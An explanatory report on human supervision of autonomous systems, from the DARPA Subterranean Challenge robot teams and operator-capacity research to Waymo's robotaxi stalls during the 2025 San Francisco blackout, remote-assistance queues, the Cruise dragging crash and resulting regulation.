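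## One supervisor and several robots underground, 2021 to 2026

A person supervising one robot may notice a failure that the robot's software has missed. This is much less likely with four robots in different tunnels, some of them out of radio range. DARPA deliberately created this situation in its Subterranean Challenge, a three-year competition that ended in September 2021 in a cavern in Louisville, Kentucky.

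### The rules of the competition

The robots had to explore an unknown course and find objects such as backpacks, ropes, mobile phones and mannequins that represented survivors. In the final, each team had an hour to find 40 objects. It scored a point for each object if it identified the type correctly and reported a location within five metres of the true one. Each team could send only 45 reports, so somebody had to check the robots' detections before reporting them.

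Once the robots entered the course, only one member of each team could communicate with them. This supervisor sat at a computer outside the entrance. Underground passages block radio signals, so some robots carried small relay stations and dropped them along the way to extend the network.

Two of the eight teams that brought robots to the final, CERBERUS and CSIRO Data61, tied for first place with 23 points each. CERBERUS was a partnership of universities and companies from several countries, and CSIRO Data61 included Australia's national science agency. CERBERUS won the tiebreak because it had scored its last point slightly earlier, with more than a minute left.

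*Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (Tranzatto, Dharmadhikari and colleagues, 2022) reports that the supervisor, working under pressure at several computers, made a significant fraction of the team's mistakes in the first two rounds. For the final, the team put all the controls on one computer and let only the robot he had selected send him live pictures.

### Sending a robot out of contact

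Most of CERBERUS's exploring fell to four ANYmals, which are four-legged walking robots. An ANYmal normally had to stay in contact. If several test messages in a row failed, it retraced its path until the link returned. But the supervisor could also give it a time budget, which let it explore beyond radio range:

1. The supervisor chose an area and a budget, which ranged from 5 to 13 minutes in the final.
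2. The robot explored by itself and stored its map and its finds while it was out of range.
3. When the time was up, it walked back. It turned back sooner if its battery was running low or if it had not moved for a set time.
4. Once in range, it sent what it had stored, and the supervisor gave it another task.

The way back could take as long as the way out, so a 13-minute budget could mean 26 minutes without news. For up to 25 minutes, a robot that fell over in its first minute out of range would look the same on the supervisor's screen as one that was finding objects. He had reason to suspect trouble only once the robot was overdue.

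The budget therefore limited how long a failure could stay hidden. With a five-minute budget, the supervisor would know of a failure within about ten minutes. The budget also limited how much information the team could lose at once, since any unsent finds were lost if a robot never returned. But a shorter budget also reduced how far a robot could explore. The busiest ANYmal averaged only about 0.28 metres per second while operating. At that speed, a robot could cover about 80 metres before turning back on a five-minute budget and about 215 metres on a 13-minute one.

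The team saw both sides of this trade-off in two practice runs. On the first day, an ANYmal that had permission to leave radio range caught a foot in a railway track. Its motors drew too much current as it tried to walk on, and it shut down. On the second day, the team kept all its robots in radio contact so they would be available for the final. The robots explored less new ground and scored six points, down from seven the day before. DARPA had rearranged the course overnight and the team had changed other settings, so the one-point difference is weak evidence that staying in contact lowered the score.

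Tranzatto and colleagues believe that short, frequent trips worked better than sending robots out for the rest of the run. They did not test the alternative, and CSIRO's team reached the same score with a different system.

### Steering by priority regions

*Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2022) describes how the CSIRO robots divided the work among themselves. When a task came up, the robots bid for it, and the best-placed one with the right equipment took it. Robots also drove back towards the base from time to time to exchange data. They shared their maps whenever they met, so one robot could bring back another's data or explore a side tunnel that another had passed. Losing a single robot therefore did less harm to the team's work.

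The supervisor could steer a robot by teleoperation, give it a waypoint or leave it alone. The team found that a fourth method, "directed autonomy", was the most effective. With this method, the supervisor assigned a task or marked a region of the map as a priority, and the robots worked out which of them would go and how.

A priority region could also apply to every path that passed through it. If a camera showed the mouth of a tunnel, the supervisor could mark just the opening, and the robots would prioritize whatever lay beyond, even though nobody knew how far the tunnel went. One such instruction can shape many later decisions and keep guiding a robot after it goes out of range, when teleoperation is no longer possible.

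### How many robots can one person run?

Looking away from a robot has much the same effect as a slow link. Crandall and Goodrich, in *Experiments in Adjustable Autonomy*, point out that an operator who turns from one robot to another adds a voluntary delay to the control of the first. They graphed a robot's effectiveness against how long its operator neglects it. For a teleoperated robot, effectiveness starts high and drops almost straight down. For a fully autonomous robot, it starts lower and stays level. A robot that follows waypoints falls between the two.

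Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, measure a robot's autonomy by its neglect time, which ends where its line on this graph drops below an acceptable level. The neglect time also gives an estimate of how many similar robots one person can run, which they call "fan-out":

number of robots = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1.

The interaction time is how long the operator needs to get a robot working properly again. If a robot can work alone for 4 minutes and then needs 1 minute of attention, one operator can handle an estimated 4 ÷ 1 + 1 = 5 robots. While the first robot works alone, the operator has time to attend to four others.

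The time a person spends thinking about one robot is hard to measure, so in *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood calculate interaction effort by dividing the time a robot stays active by the number of robots a person manages to run. If each robot stays active for five minutes in total and one person keeps five of them busy, the effort is one minute per robot.

The simple formula assumes that each robot gets attention as soon as it needs it. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) adds the time that robots spend waiting. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAV's* (Corbin, Kunzi and Yue, 2009), a student presentation on that work, lists three kinds of wait: while the operator finds and carries out a solution, while the operator is busy with another robot, and while the operator has not yet responded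 to a new situation.

If waiting adds one minute to each interaction in the example, the estimate falls to 4 ÷ (1 + 1) + 1 = 3 robots. In Cummings and Mitchell's simulation of drones, waiting reduced the estimate by up to 67%, mostly because operators had lost situation awareness. Even with highly automated drones that needed the operator only for exceptions, the estimate fell by 36%.

The result is still an upper limit, because the formula leaves out several things:

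- Robots do not take turns to get into trouble. If each of five robots needs help a fifth of the time at random, two or more need it at once about 26% of the time. With three robots, this falls to about 10%.
- The wait for a busy operator gets longer as the number of robots grows, so a designer cannot fix the wait first and then calculate the number.
- The operator may misjudge the neglect time. Someone who checks a robot every two minutes although it could manage four can run only 2 ÷ 1 + 1 = 3 robots.
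- Robots in a team may need different amounts of attention, and they can block each other's way.
- The operator usually has other work. If checking detections takes half the operator's time, five robots become two and a half.

Tranzatto and colleagues report that their supervisor at the Subterranean Challenge spent most of his time checking detections, and that he sent no new exploration goals during the last seven minutes of the final. Their four ANYmals spent a combined 214 minutes on the course and were operating for just under half of that time. Some of the rest may have been spent waiting for the supervisor, but it also includes time when robots could no longer move. It is therefore unclear from these figures whether four robots were too many for him.

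### Twelve missions with and without steering

Robinson and colleagues first reviewed four one-hour runs that the CSIRO team had held in caves in Queensland. Operators had teleoperated the robots for only about two minutes per run. The researchers therefore questioned whether the robots needed an operator at all, and set up a controlled experiment at a test site in Brisbane.

The study consisted of twelve half-hour missions over three days, with a different course and 16 hidden objects each day. A mission normally used two tracked robots and one four-legged Spot, but two missions added a second Spot. The two operators were experts, each with about 100 earlier runs. In half the missions, the operator could steer the robots in any way. In the other half, the robots explored by themselves, and the operator only confirmed or rejected their detections. Safety observers walked behind the robots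 and could stop them.

The operators and robots together found 90 of 96 objects, compared with 81 for the robots alone. The 81 seems too high, because the paper's lists for the individual missions add up to 79. The total reaches 81 only if it includes two objects that the operator confirmed after time had run out.

| Missions | Objects found with steering | Objects found without steering |
|---|---|---|
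| 1 and 2 | 15 | 15 |
| 3 and 4 | 16 | 13 |
| 5 and 6 | 14 | 7 |
| 7 and 8 | 14 | 14 |
| 9 and 10 | 15 | 14 |
| 11 and 12 | 16 | 16 |

In three of the six pairs, steering made no difference to the number of objects found. Most of steering's advantage came from missions 5 and 6, where an obstacle had narrowed a passage. On the unsteered run, a robot squeezed through but then received no task that would have taken it further. The operator thought brief teleoperation or a couple of waypoints would have got it moving again.

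Steered robots also covered about 11% more ground and found their first object sooner, after 2 minutes 24 seconds on average instead of 3 minutes 2 seconds. But when operators could steer, they took longer to look at a detection (1 minute 43 seconds instead of 1 minute 8 seconds) and then to get it scored (another 1 minute 41 seconds instead of 31 seconds).

The order of the missions may explain some of this delay. Each operator steered the robots first, then watched them explore the same course with the objects in the same places. By the second run, the operators had seen most of the objects, which would have made the pictures easier to judge. The order is less likely to explain why the steered robots found more, since the operators did not yet know the course when they steered.

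Operators mostly steered the robots lightly, using directed autonomy for 70% of the mission time, and rarely drove them by hand. The paper's figures for teleoperation are all low, but they don't agree. It gives both 7.6% and 1.25%, as well as an average of 2 minutes 3 seconds per mission, which is 6.8% of half an hour, or 2.3% of the combined time of three robots.

### Safety stops and hidden faults

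Robinson and colleagues counted two safety events in the steered missions and three in the unsteered ones. In the steered missions, an observer stopped one robot before it could fall on a steep ramp, and another robot fell into a ditch. In the unsteered missions, one robot caught on some equipment, another fell over, and a third pulled temporary fencing into its tracks.

The paper reports one event per 563 minutes of robot time with steering and one per 371 minutes without. Both figures are about twice what they should be. Each half of the experiment used 19 robots for 30 minutes, or 570 minutes of robot time, so the two events with steering and three without work out to one per 285 minutes and one per 190. A difference of one event could easily be chance.

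The researchers expected operators to get robots out of trouble faster with steering. They conclude that this happened but report no recovery times that could confirm it. The robots stayed stopped for about 13 minutes in total with steering and 27 without. These times mainly reflect how early in the mission the trouble occurred, because a robot that an observer had stopped for safety stayed off until the end of the mission.

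The interviews give better evidence of how an operator can lose track of a robot. One operator said that he could not tell when a robot had a motor fault: "I have to wait until I get to that robot". He could see only then that it had not moved. The radio link was working, but he had no alert to the fault. This delay is the third kind of wait in the fan-out estimate, and it gets longer with every robot the operator has to check first. He asked for an alert system so that he could reach such robots sooner.

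The operators also became more willing to leave the robots alone after watching them work on their own. One recalled an earlier run in a cave where he and a colleague did not trust the autonomy and took control. The robots rolled over and damaged their hardware. Another noticed that he had wanted to intervene more on one mission, but could not tell whether the cause was his bad mood that day or a harder course.

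### When novices and experts step in

Robinson's team could study only experts because nobody else could run the system. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026) used a simulator with the same autonomy software and operator interface to study 11 novices, 11 people with some knowledge of robotics, and five experienced operators.

Each person watched one tracked robot explore four tunnels. The robot eventually got stuck in a narrow passage, at a dead end or near an obstacle, or in one case failed to enter an unexplored tunnel. People could intervene once in each tunnel by placing a waypoint. Everyone watched the same recording until they intervened. The recording then stopped, and the researchers simulated what the robot would have done with the waypoint and measured how much ground it covered.

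The researchers defined the right moment to intervene as ten seconds after the robot got stuck at the planned point of failure. Novices stepped in significantly earlier than the other two groups, usually because the robot had stopped, come close to a wall or returned to an area it had already covered. The more experienced people gave it time to recover on its own. Experience also helped people decide where to send the robot. In the first tunnel, novices and people with some knowledge directed it into the narrow passage that was causing the trouble, while experts directed it away.

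Robots covered more ground after help from the two more experienced groups than they did alone. After help from novices, they did not do significantly better than alone, and in some cases they did worse. The novices were still about as confident as the experts, rating their confidence at 7.0 out of 10 compared with 6.8, while the middle group rated theirs at 4.2. Eight of the 27 participants did not answer the confidence question. None of the participants saw what happened after they placed a waypoint, so the novices had no chance to find out that they were overconfident.

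In the third tunnel, the robot did better by itself than with human help. It had no serious difficulty until near the end, when it chose a long tunnel it had already explored over a shorter one it had not. Anyone who stepped in before then interrupted a robot that was working well. Only a few people noticed the robot's mistake and corrected it.

The differences between the groups are less certain than they appear from the published statistics. Each of the 27 people did four runs, and the calculations seem to treat all 108 runs as independent, although someone who is cautious in one tunnel will probably be cautious in the others. Treating the runs as independent makes chance differences look more significant than they are. The experienced group also had only five members.

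The comparison with the robot alone also seems to rest on one unaided run per tunnel, so the study's failure to find a clear benefit from novice help does not show that such help is useless. Allowing only one intervention per recording also leaves out much of a supervisor's work, such as correcting a bad waypoint or attending to another robot.

### Waiting or stepping in

One person in the middle group waited 10 to 20 seconds when a robot got stuck against a wall, because it sometimes freed itself in that time. Waiting can save the supervisor time. Suppose 60% of stuck robots free themselves within 20 seconds, the rest never do, and each intervention takes a minute. A supervisor who always steps in at once spends 60 seconds on each stuck robot. One who waits 20 seconds first has to help only 40% of them, which takes an average of 24 seconds per stuck robot. The wait delays each robot that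 needs help by 20 seconds.

The supervisor can spend the 36 seconds saved on other robots, but waiting is a bad choice when the robot could be damaged. If a robot on a slope has a 5% chance of tipping over during the wait and 15 minutes of its mission left, the expected loss is 45 seconds of robot time (0.05 × 900 seconds). The loss is larger if the robot could also hurt someone or block a passage for the rest of the team.

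Supervisors sometimes need to act before a robot gets stuck. One of Robinson's operators watched a Spot walk into a patch of grass during an unsteered mission and thought he could have prevented its fall by moving it away. On a later mission, the same operator judged the course's playground area dangerous and kept other robots out once one had explored it. Such restrictions are especially useful before a robot leaves radio range, because the supervisor can't redirect it afterward.

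When a supervisor steps in, it is usually best to try a light intervention first. Marking a region or setting a waypoint takes a moment and lets the robot find its own way. Teleoperation can be much faster over a good link, but one of Robinson's operators said that "as soon as you have to grab the joystick, you can't do anything else". He preferred to steer a robot for ten seconds to get it through a gap and then switch it back to autonomy.

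Robots also need help that would be unnecessary if the mission were about to end. One CERBERUS robot was at a staircase whose lower part its laser scanner had never captured. The planning software could not find a route down, and waiting would not have helped, so the supervisor gave the robot a waypoint at the bottom.

### Which alerts help

Most participants in Jiang's study wanted the robot to ask for help rather than wait for them to notice that it needed help. Jiang and colleagues say this preference was strongest among novices, although their test found no significant effect of expertise. They suggest giving novices more guidance and interrupting experts less.

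An alert helps most when it reports something the supervisor cannot see but can still act on. Good examples are the motor fault in Brisbane and a robot that has run out of tasks. A useful message names the robot, the problem and what the robot will do if nobody answers. "Spot 1: motor fault, stopped, cannot recover" needs attention now, while "ANYmal 2: blocked, trying another route" can wait.

A robot that is out of range cannot send an alert, so the base station has to raise one. If the supervisor allows eight minutes for exploring, the station can start a 16-minute timer when the robot leaves contact, add a margin for slow ground, and raise the alert if the robot has not reappeared by then. The alert should show where the robot went out of range and which area it was supposed to explore. Another robot could then look for it, or at least avoid the same route.

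An operator who receives too many messages can miss the ones that matter. CERBERUS played a sound for each new detection and queued the reports in order of arrival. For the final, the team set its gas sensors to react at 1,500 parts per million of carbon dioxide, half DARPA's official value, to detect leaks from further away. One ANYmal sent 30 gas reports in five minutes as it moved around a single leak, because the software reported the leak again each time it revised the position.

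The supervisor had to check these reports while directing the robots, and the team scored no points between the 15th and the 33rd minute. At half a minute each, 30 reports would take 15 minutes to check. The CSIRO team also had to accept many false detections to avoid missing real objects, but its robots tracked each object on board and sent far fewer reports. CERBERUS could have updated the existing entry for the leak instead of adding a new report, and listed robot faults separately above the detections.

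In the third tunnel of Jiang's study, the robot was re-entering an explored tunnel with an unexplored one close by. To catch this mistake, the software would have had to compare the chosen route with the map and report the problem. An alarm for stalled motion would not have helped, because the robot had no fault and was still moving.

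## Waymo's stalled cars in the San Francisco blackout, 2025

At the Subterranean Challenge, one supervisor fell behind while checking 30 reports from a single robot. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, had a similar problem on public roads on 20 December 2025. A power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco, and Waymo's cars sent more requests for human confirmation than its staff could keep up with. Cars stood in the road while waiting for a reply.

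### From the fire to the suspension of service

The power cut began with a fire at a PG&E substation. It affected 130,000 homes and businesses, nearly a third of the utility's customers in the city, according to Fortune (2025).

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns crossing. *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), Waymo's own account, reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the blackout. But the software sometimes sends a person a request to confirm that its choice is the safest, and the blackout caused a spike in these requests. Some cars stopped before an intersection with their hazard lights blinking, while others stopped in the middle of one.

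A committee of the city's Board of Supervisors held a hearing on the blackout on 2 March 2026. The Voice of San Francisco reports that Chinmay Jain, a product director at Waymo, said the cars coped at first but requests built up as the blackout lasted into the evening. Mary Ellen Carroll, head of the city's Department of Emergency Management, said her staff had trouble with driverless cars "almost immediately". Both accounts could be right, since a few stopped cars can block a busy street long before most of the fleet has trouble.

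Passengers could not get answers either. Transport Topics (2025) reported that one of them, an engineer named Riva, spent about three minutes trying to reach customer support from a stopped car. He thought the car could not handle all the people crossing the street.

Waymo did not suspend its service at once. Its protocol was to get riders to their destinations first, and PG&E's estimates of when the power would return were too optimistic. Waymo eventually ordered the cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to their depots in waves. Normal service had resumed by Sunday evening, according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

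### How many cars stopped

Waymo's data list 1,593 stoppages in the affected area. Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, reports that each lasted at least two minutes. Waymo at first refused to disclose the number, calling it a trade secret, and a judge reprimanded the company.

Some accounts misreported this figure as more than 1,500 stalled cars. A Waymo spokesperson told The Voice of San Francisco that just over 800 of its cars entered the area between noon and 11 p.m. That is an average of about two long stops per car, and there was one long stop for every 4.4 dark signals the cars crossed. Some of the stops may have happened away from signals or in ordinary gridlock. Even so, the ratio of stops to signals suggests that cars needed help far more often than Waymo implied when it wrote that they "may occasionally" ask for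 confirmation.

SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, counts at least 63 cases in which someone had to retrieve a car in person. Waymo told KQED (*Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?*, 2026) that its roadside staff or tow trucks had retrieved 62 cars and that first responders had moved two. By either count, someone had to come and move the car in about 4% of the long stops. Waymo declined to tell the supervisors how long the cars had blocked traffic.

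A few badly placed cars can do serious harm. At least three of Waymo's cars hindered the emergency services, according to SFCTA. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters responding to two fires, including the substation fire itself. City staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold.

### The agent advises and the car drives

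Remote assistance differs from teleoperation in that the car does the driving and a person only answers its questions. Waymo explained its version in February 2026 in a letter to Edward Markey, a US senator who was investigating the practice. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) published the letter along with those of other companies. A request works like this:

1. The car meets an ambiguous situation and sends a question.
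2. The system passes the question to a free agent who has the right training for it.
3. The agent answers, or suggests a path around an obstacle.
4. The car compares the advice with what its sensors show, then uses or rejects it.
5. The agent returns to the pool and may next help a car in another city.

The car controls its own steering and brakes throughout. It also keeps working on the question, and Waymo says the car usually finds the answer before the agent replies.

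The agents do only part of the job of someone supervising a rescue robot. They do not watch the cars between requests, so they are not looking for problems that a car has failed to detect.

Tesla said in its letter that, as a last resort, staff may take direct control of a car that has stopped or nearly stopped and drive it remotely at up to 10 miles (16 kilometres) per hour. Waymo has a tool that lets an agent prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 miles per hour, but said in February that it had used the tool only in training.

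Direct control might have freed some of the cars that agents could not get moving with advice. But it would have occupied an agent for the whole manoeuvre, so using it for every request would probably have lengthened the delays.

About half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines, and Supervisor Bilal Mahmood asked how the company could justify relying on them in an emergency. Jain told the hearing that the agents' location had made no difference in the blackout, and the figures support him as far as signal delay goes. A message typically takes about 250 milliseconds to travel between a car and an agent abroad, and 150 milliseconds for one in the United States. The extra tenth of a second could matter to someone steering a car, but it is too short to explain a two-minute stop.

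### How the queue grows

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) says that about 70 agents are on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. KQED reported that Waymo employs 70 agents, but a service that runs day and night needs several times as many people as are on duty at once.

This is one agent for about 43 cars. If an agent takes 30 seconds to handle a request, the robots-per-operator estimate from multi-robot research implies that each car must drive for about 21 minutes between requests. Waymo says agents reply in "a matter of seconds" on average, but it has not published how many requests it received in the blackout or how long agents took to handle them. The following example is therefore only an illustration.

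If 70 agents each take 30 seconds per request, they can answer 140 requests a minute. If 200 requests arrive every minute, the backlog grows by 60 a minute:

| Time since the surge began | Requests waiting | Wait for a new request |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 300 | 2 min 9 s |
| 10 minutes | 600 | 4 min 17 s |
| 15 minutes | 900 | 6 min 26 s |

Less than five minutes into the surge, cars that ask for help already wait two minutes, long enough for the city to count each as a stoppage. If the surge ends after ten minutes and the rate falls to 100 requests a minute, the agents can reduce the backlog by only 40 a minute, so clearing it takes another 15 minutes.

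In practice the rate would not stay constant. A waiting car sends no new requests, which slows the growth of the queue. But it also blocks the cars behind it, some of which may then need help getting around it.

To keep up with 200 requests a minute, Waymo would need 100 agents instead of 70, answers in 21 seconds instead of 30, or 30% fewer requests from its cars.

### Why spare staff were not enough

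Waymo says in its letter that it plans staffing from records of requests by city, time of day and expected mileage. This works well when cars run into trouble independently, because they usually don't all need help at the same time.

Suppose each of 3,000 cars asks for help at random times, once every 30 minutes on average. Together they make about 100 requests a minute. The number varies, but it exceeds 140 for only about one minute in eleven days, and 70 agents would soon catch up, so that many would seem plenty on an ordinary day.

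If a blackout makes 300 of those cars, a tenth of the fleet, request help once every two minutes, they make 150 requests a minute. The other 2,700 still make 90. The total of 240 is far above the 140 the agents can handle, and it stays there until the power returns or the cars leave the area. The spare capacity was enough for chance variation, but it is too small when many cars need help for the same reason.

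Sharing agents between cities spreads this problem. A car in Phoenix that needed help during the San Francisco blackout could have joined the same queue, unless Waymo reserved some agents for other cities.

Waymo told the hearing that the same surge delayed the hotline for first responders. Two or three people assigned only to that line could easily have handled the city's 31 calls, though other callers may have used it too. With a separate team, requests from hundreds of cars about traffic lights would not have delayed firefighters' calls.

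Philip Koopman, an autonomous vehicle safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, called the blackout an "operational management failure" in Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*. The description fits, since most of the cars could cross intersections where the traffic lights were out. They stopped because Waymo had designed them to check with staff and had too few staff to respond.

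### What a car should do while it waits

If a Waymo car can't keep a stable connection, it is supposed to find a safe place to pull over. But Waymo attributes the delays in the blackout to the backlog of requests, not to broken links. A watchdog timer that checks only for a signal would not react during such a backlog, because the signal keeps arriving even when nobody is free to answer the car's request.

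A car can use a second timer to limit how long it waits for an answer. After 30 seconds at the edge of a dark intersection, for example, it could cross if its sensors showed a clear gap, or turn into a side street and park. A car that stops in the middle should clear the intersection first. Each option requires the car to judge its surroundings without help, so the designer has to decide in advance which decisions a car may make on its own.

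Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution early in its deployment, when its fleet was smaller. At the hearing, Jain said that the company could now send a message to all its cars during a regional outage, so they no longer had to request confirmation at traffic lights that were out. One message replaces thousands of nearly identical requests caused by the same outage. But it also removes a human check from all those intersections, so a mistake in the new procedure could affect every car that follows it.

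Waymo also told the supervisors that it had given hotline staff more training, set up a triage system to handle urgent problems first, and improved its ability to bring in extra people, though it would not say how many. The fire department and Carroll's department both wanted their "avoid the area" notices to go straight into Waymo's software, but the company did not commit to that.

Another way to limit the queue for remote help is to reduce the number of cars on the road. Zoox, a rival company, wrote to Markey that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and makes fewer robotaxis available if necessary. If Waymo had stopped accepting new rides when waiting times first rose, fewer cars would have reached the dark intersections, and passengers already on board could still have finished their trips.

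### The wrong answer about a school bus

A quick reply from remote assistance does not help if it is wrong. On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and both stop arms extended. The car sent remote assistance the question: "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus.

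The account comes from NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report that does not yet give a probable cause. Five human-driven cars also passed the bus, four of them before the agent replied. There was no crash.

The software had correctly stopped the car before it requested confirmation from a human agent. The agent answered "No", which led the car to commit a traffic violation. Neither overseas staffing nor a missing answer was to blame, and investigators have not yet explained why the agent gave that answer.

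Waymo says its cars can reject bad advice. A car can check a suggested path fairly easily, because a cyclist in the way will show up on its sensors. But when a car asks a question because its sensors left it uncertain, it can't check the answer as easily.

One remedy is to require stronger evidence for moving than for staying put, because passing a bus that is loading could kill a child, while waiting behind it unnecessarily wastes some time. Waymo could require two agents to agree before a car passes. If each was wrong once in 100 times and their mistakes were independent, both would be wrong once in 10,000. But two people looking at the same unclear picture may well make the same mistake, and checking each request twice doubles the agents' work.

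In December 2025, a month before the incident, Waymo announced a recall to update the software of 3,067 cars. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, was already examining reports of Waymo cars passing school buses. Talk 1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports that a Waymo car passed a school bus again in Austin on 25 March.

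### When Cruise's car moved too soon

Waymo's cars caused harm in the blackout by standing still while they waited for people to respond. A robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, caused worse harm in October 2023 when it moved without waiting for a response. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the accident from two investigation reports that Cruise commissioned, one from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one from the engineering consultancy Exponent.

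A woman was crossing a street in San Francisco against the signal when a human-driven car hit her and threw her into the path of the Cruise car:

| Time from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 2.9 seconds before | The other car hits the woman at 21.7 mph (35 km/h) |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h), and its software wrongly registers a side impact |
| 1.78 seconds | The Cruise car stops with the woman underneath |
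| 1.83 seconds | It starts to pull over |
| Within 5 seconds | Remote staff connect and see that it is already moving |
| 5.8 seconds | The software detects wheel slip and begins to slow the car |
| 8.8 seconds | The car comes to its final stop |

The car dragged the woman about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 miles (12 kilometres) per hour. She survived with serious injuries. Without the wheel slip, the car might have continued for up to 100 feet.

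Exponent found that three software errors led the car to keep moving, according to Carrier Management (2024). The software incorrectly determined where the woman was, which part of the car had hit her, and where the car was. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, which should have stopped the car, but the software only briefly detected them and did not identify what they were.

Engineers call the state the car was trying to reach a "minimal risk condition". The industry defines this as a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, though not necessarily the safest state available. Pulling over is sensible after a light scrape on a busy road, but very dangerous if someone is under the car.

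The car stood still for only a twentieth of a second, so no remote agent could have intervened in time. Waymo's one-way messages in the US typically take three times as long. The car therefore needed a rule to stay put until someone had checked. Koopman argues that the car, having lost track of a pedestrian it had probably hit, should at least have needed permission from the remote centre to move again.

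Waymo told Markey in a letter that its cars are designed to pull over after detecting a collision, whether or not an agent confirms it. Pulling over is safe only if the car can reliably detect whether anyone is trapped. The NTSB reports that after a Waymo car hit a student in Santa Monica, the car stopped in its lane. The student walked to the kerb and reported minor injuries. A remote agent called the emergency services and later directed the car to the side of the road. This sequence was safer than Cruise's, but it did not test whether the car could detect someone underneath, because the student had already walked clear.

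The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. According to a statement by Cruise, the DMV said it did so partly because the company had failed to disclose the dragging at a meeting the morning after it happened.

### Waymo's safety record and its critics

Waymo argues that its cars prevent far more harm than they cause. It says that over their first 127 million driverless miles, they had 90% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers in the same areas. At the hearing, it put the reduction for San Francisco at 88%.

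These are the company's own comparisons, and they measure crashes. They do not count an ambulance stuck behind a stationary Waymo for 40 minutes, even if the delay harms the patient. The blackout figures also do not show that the cars are dangerous in ordinary traffic. A city has to weigh crashes and stalled cars separately, because it cannot predict from a small number of crashes how the fleet will behave when thousands of signals fail.

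*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a critical report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, states that all seven companies the office questioned refused to disclose how often remote staff help their cars. Waymo replied that the raw number of requests is a poor measure of performance because its cars resolve most of them alone. This is a fair point about driving, but anyone planning for a blackout needs to know how many requests arrive each minute and how quickly agents answer them.

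The investigators also object to the overseas agents' signal delay and to their holding local driving licences instead of US ones. The licence objection is stronger, since traffic rules differ between countries. On signal delay, they cite research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but they acknowledge that nobody has established a limit for remote assistance.

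An outside firm, TÜV SÜD, audited Waymo's remote assistance programme in 2025 and found that it followed the industry's recommended practice. According to Waymo, the audit covered training, daily operations and whether agents were advising the cars instead of driving them. A programme can meet all these criteria and still have too few agents for a citywide emergency.

### Rules on remote operation

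San Francisco cannot regulate robotaxis itself. In California, the DMV regulates the safety of driverless cars and the Public Utilities Commission regulates paid rides. The state's rules already covered the training of remote staff (Zoox's letter cites the section the company follows), but a well-trained agent can still face a queue of 600 requests.

The state law AB 1777, passed in 2024, addresses part of the problem. KQED reports that from 1 July 2026 it requires companies to run a phone line on which first responders can reach a human operator within 30 seconds. The law also covers emergency geofencing, which lets first responders mark an area for driverless cars to avoid.

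The 30-second limit applies only to answering the phone. The fire department's deputy chief told the hearing that remote staff sometimes could not move a stopped car even after firefighters had reached them by phone. A company could therefore meet the limit and still leave an ambulance waiting. Geofencing could help more if it kept cars away before they got stuck.

No federal standards for remote assistance existed when the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey published its findings in the spring of 2026. The office announced a bill that would cover the location and qualifications of remote staff, signal delay and reporting. None of these provisions would directly limit how long a car may wait for an answer. A rule on waiting time could require companies to show, in a drill or simulation, how quickly they would answer if every traffic light in a district failed at once.

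### Stoppages since the blackout

Waymo kept growing after the blackout and was operating in 15 US cities by August 2026, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026). The day before the San Francisco hearing, a Waymo car blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin. KQED reports that traffic involving Waymo's cars broke down in San Francisco again on 4 July, and that the mayor later asked the state for tighter rules.

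The problem extends beyond Waymo and the United States. Hively (2026) reports in *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* that at least 100 robotaxis stopped in Wuhan, China. So many simultaneous stops suggest a shared cause, though not necessarily a queue of requests for help.

On 18 November 2026, Waymo paused its San Francisco service during heavy rain after several cars blocked intersections on flooded streets. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports that the company had recalled nearly 4,000 cars in May, after one drove into a flooded road in San Antonio. Waymo updated the software, but another car later drove into a flooded street in Atlanta. The message about dark traffic lights would not have helped in these floods. Heavy rain can affect as many cars at once as a power cut, but the depth of the water varies from street to street,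 so a single instruction to the fleet is less useful.

The DMV had barred Waymo from California's freeways the day before the November pause, and the company then took its cars off freeways nationwide. Among other incidents, one car had tried to drive past a rolling roadblock, in which police weave across the lanes to slow the traffic behind them. Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that Waymo announced another recall two days after the pause. It covered closed freeway lanes and intersections where people direct traffic by hand, as police had done during the blackout.
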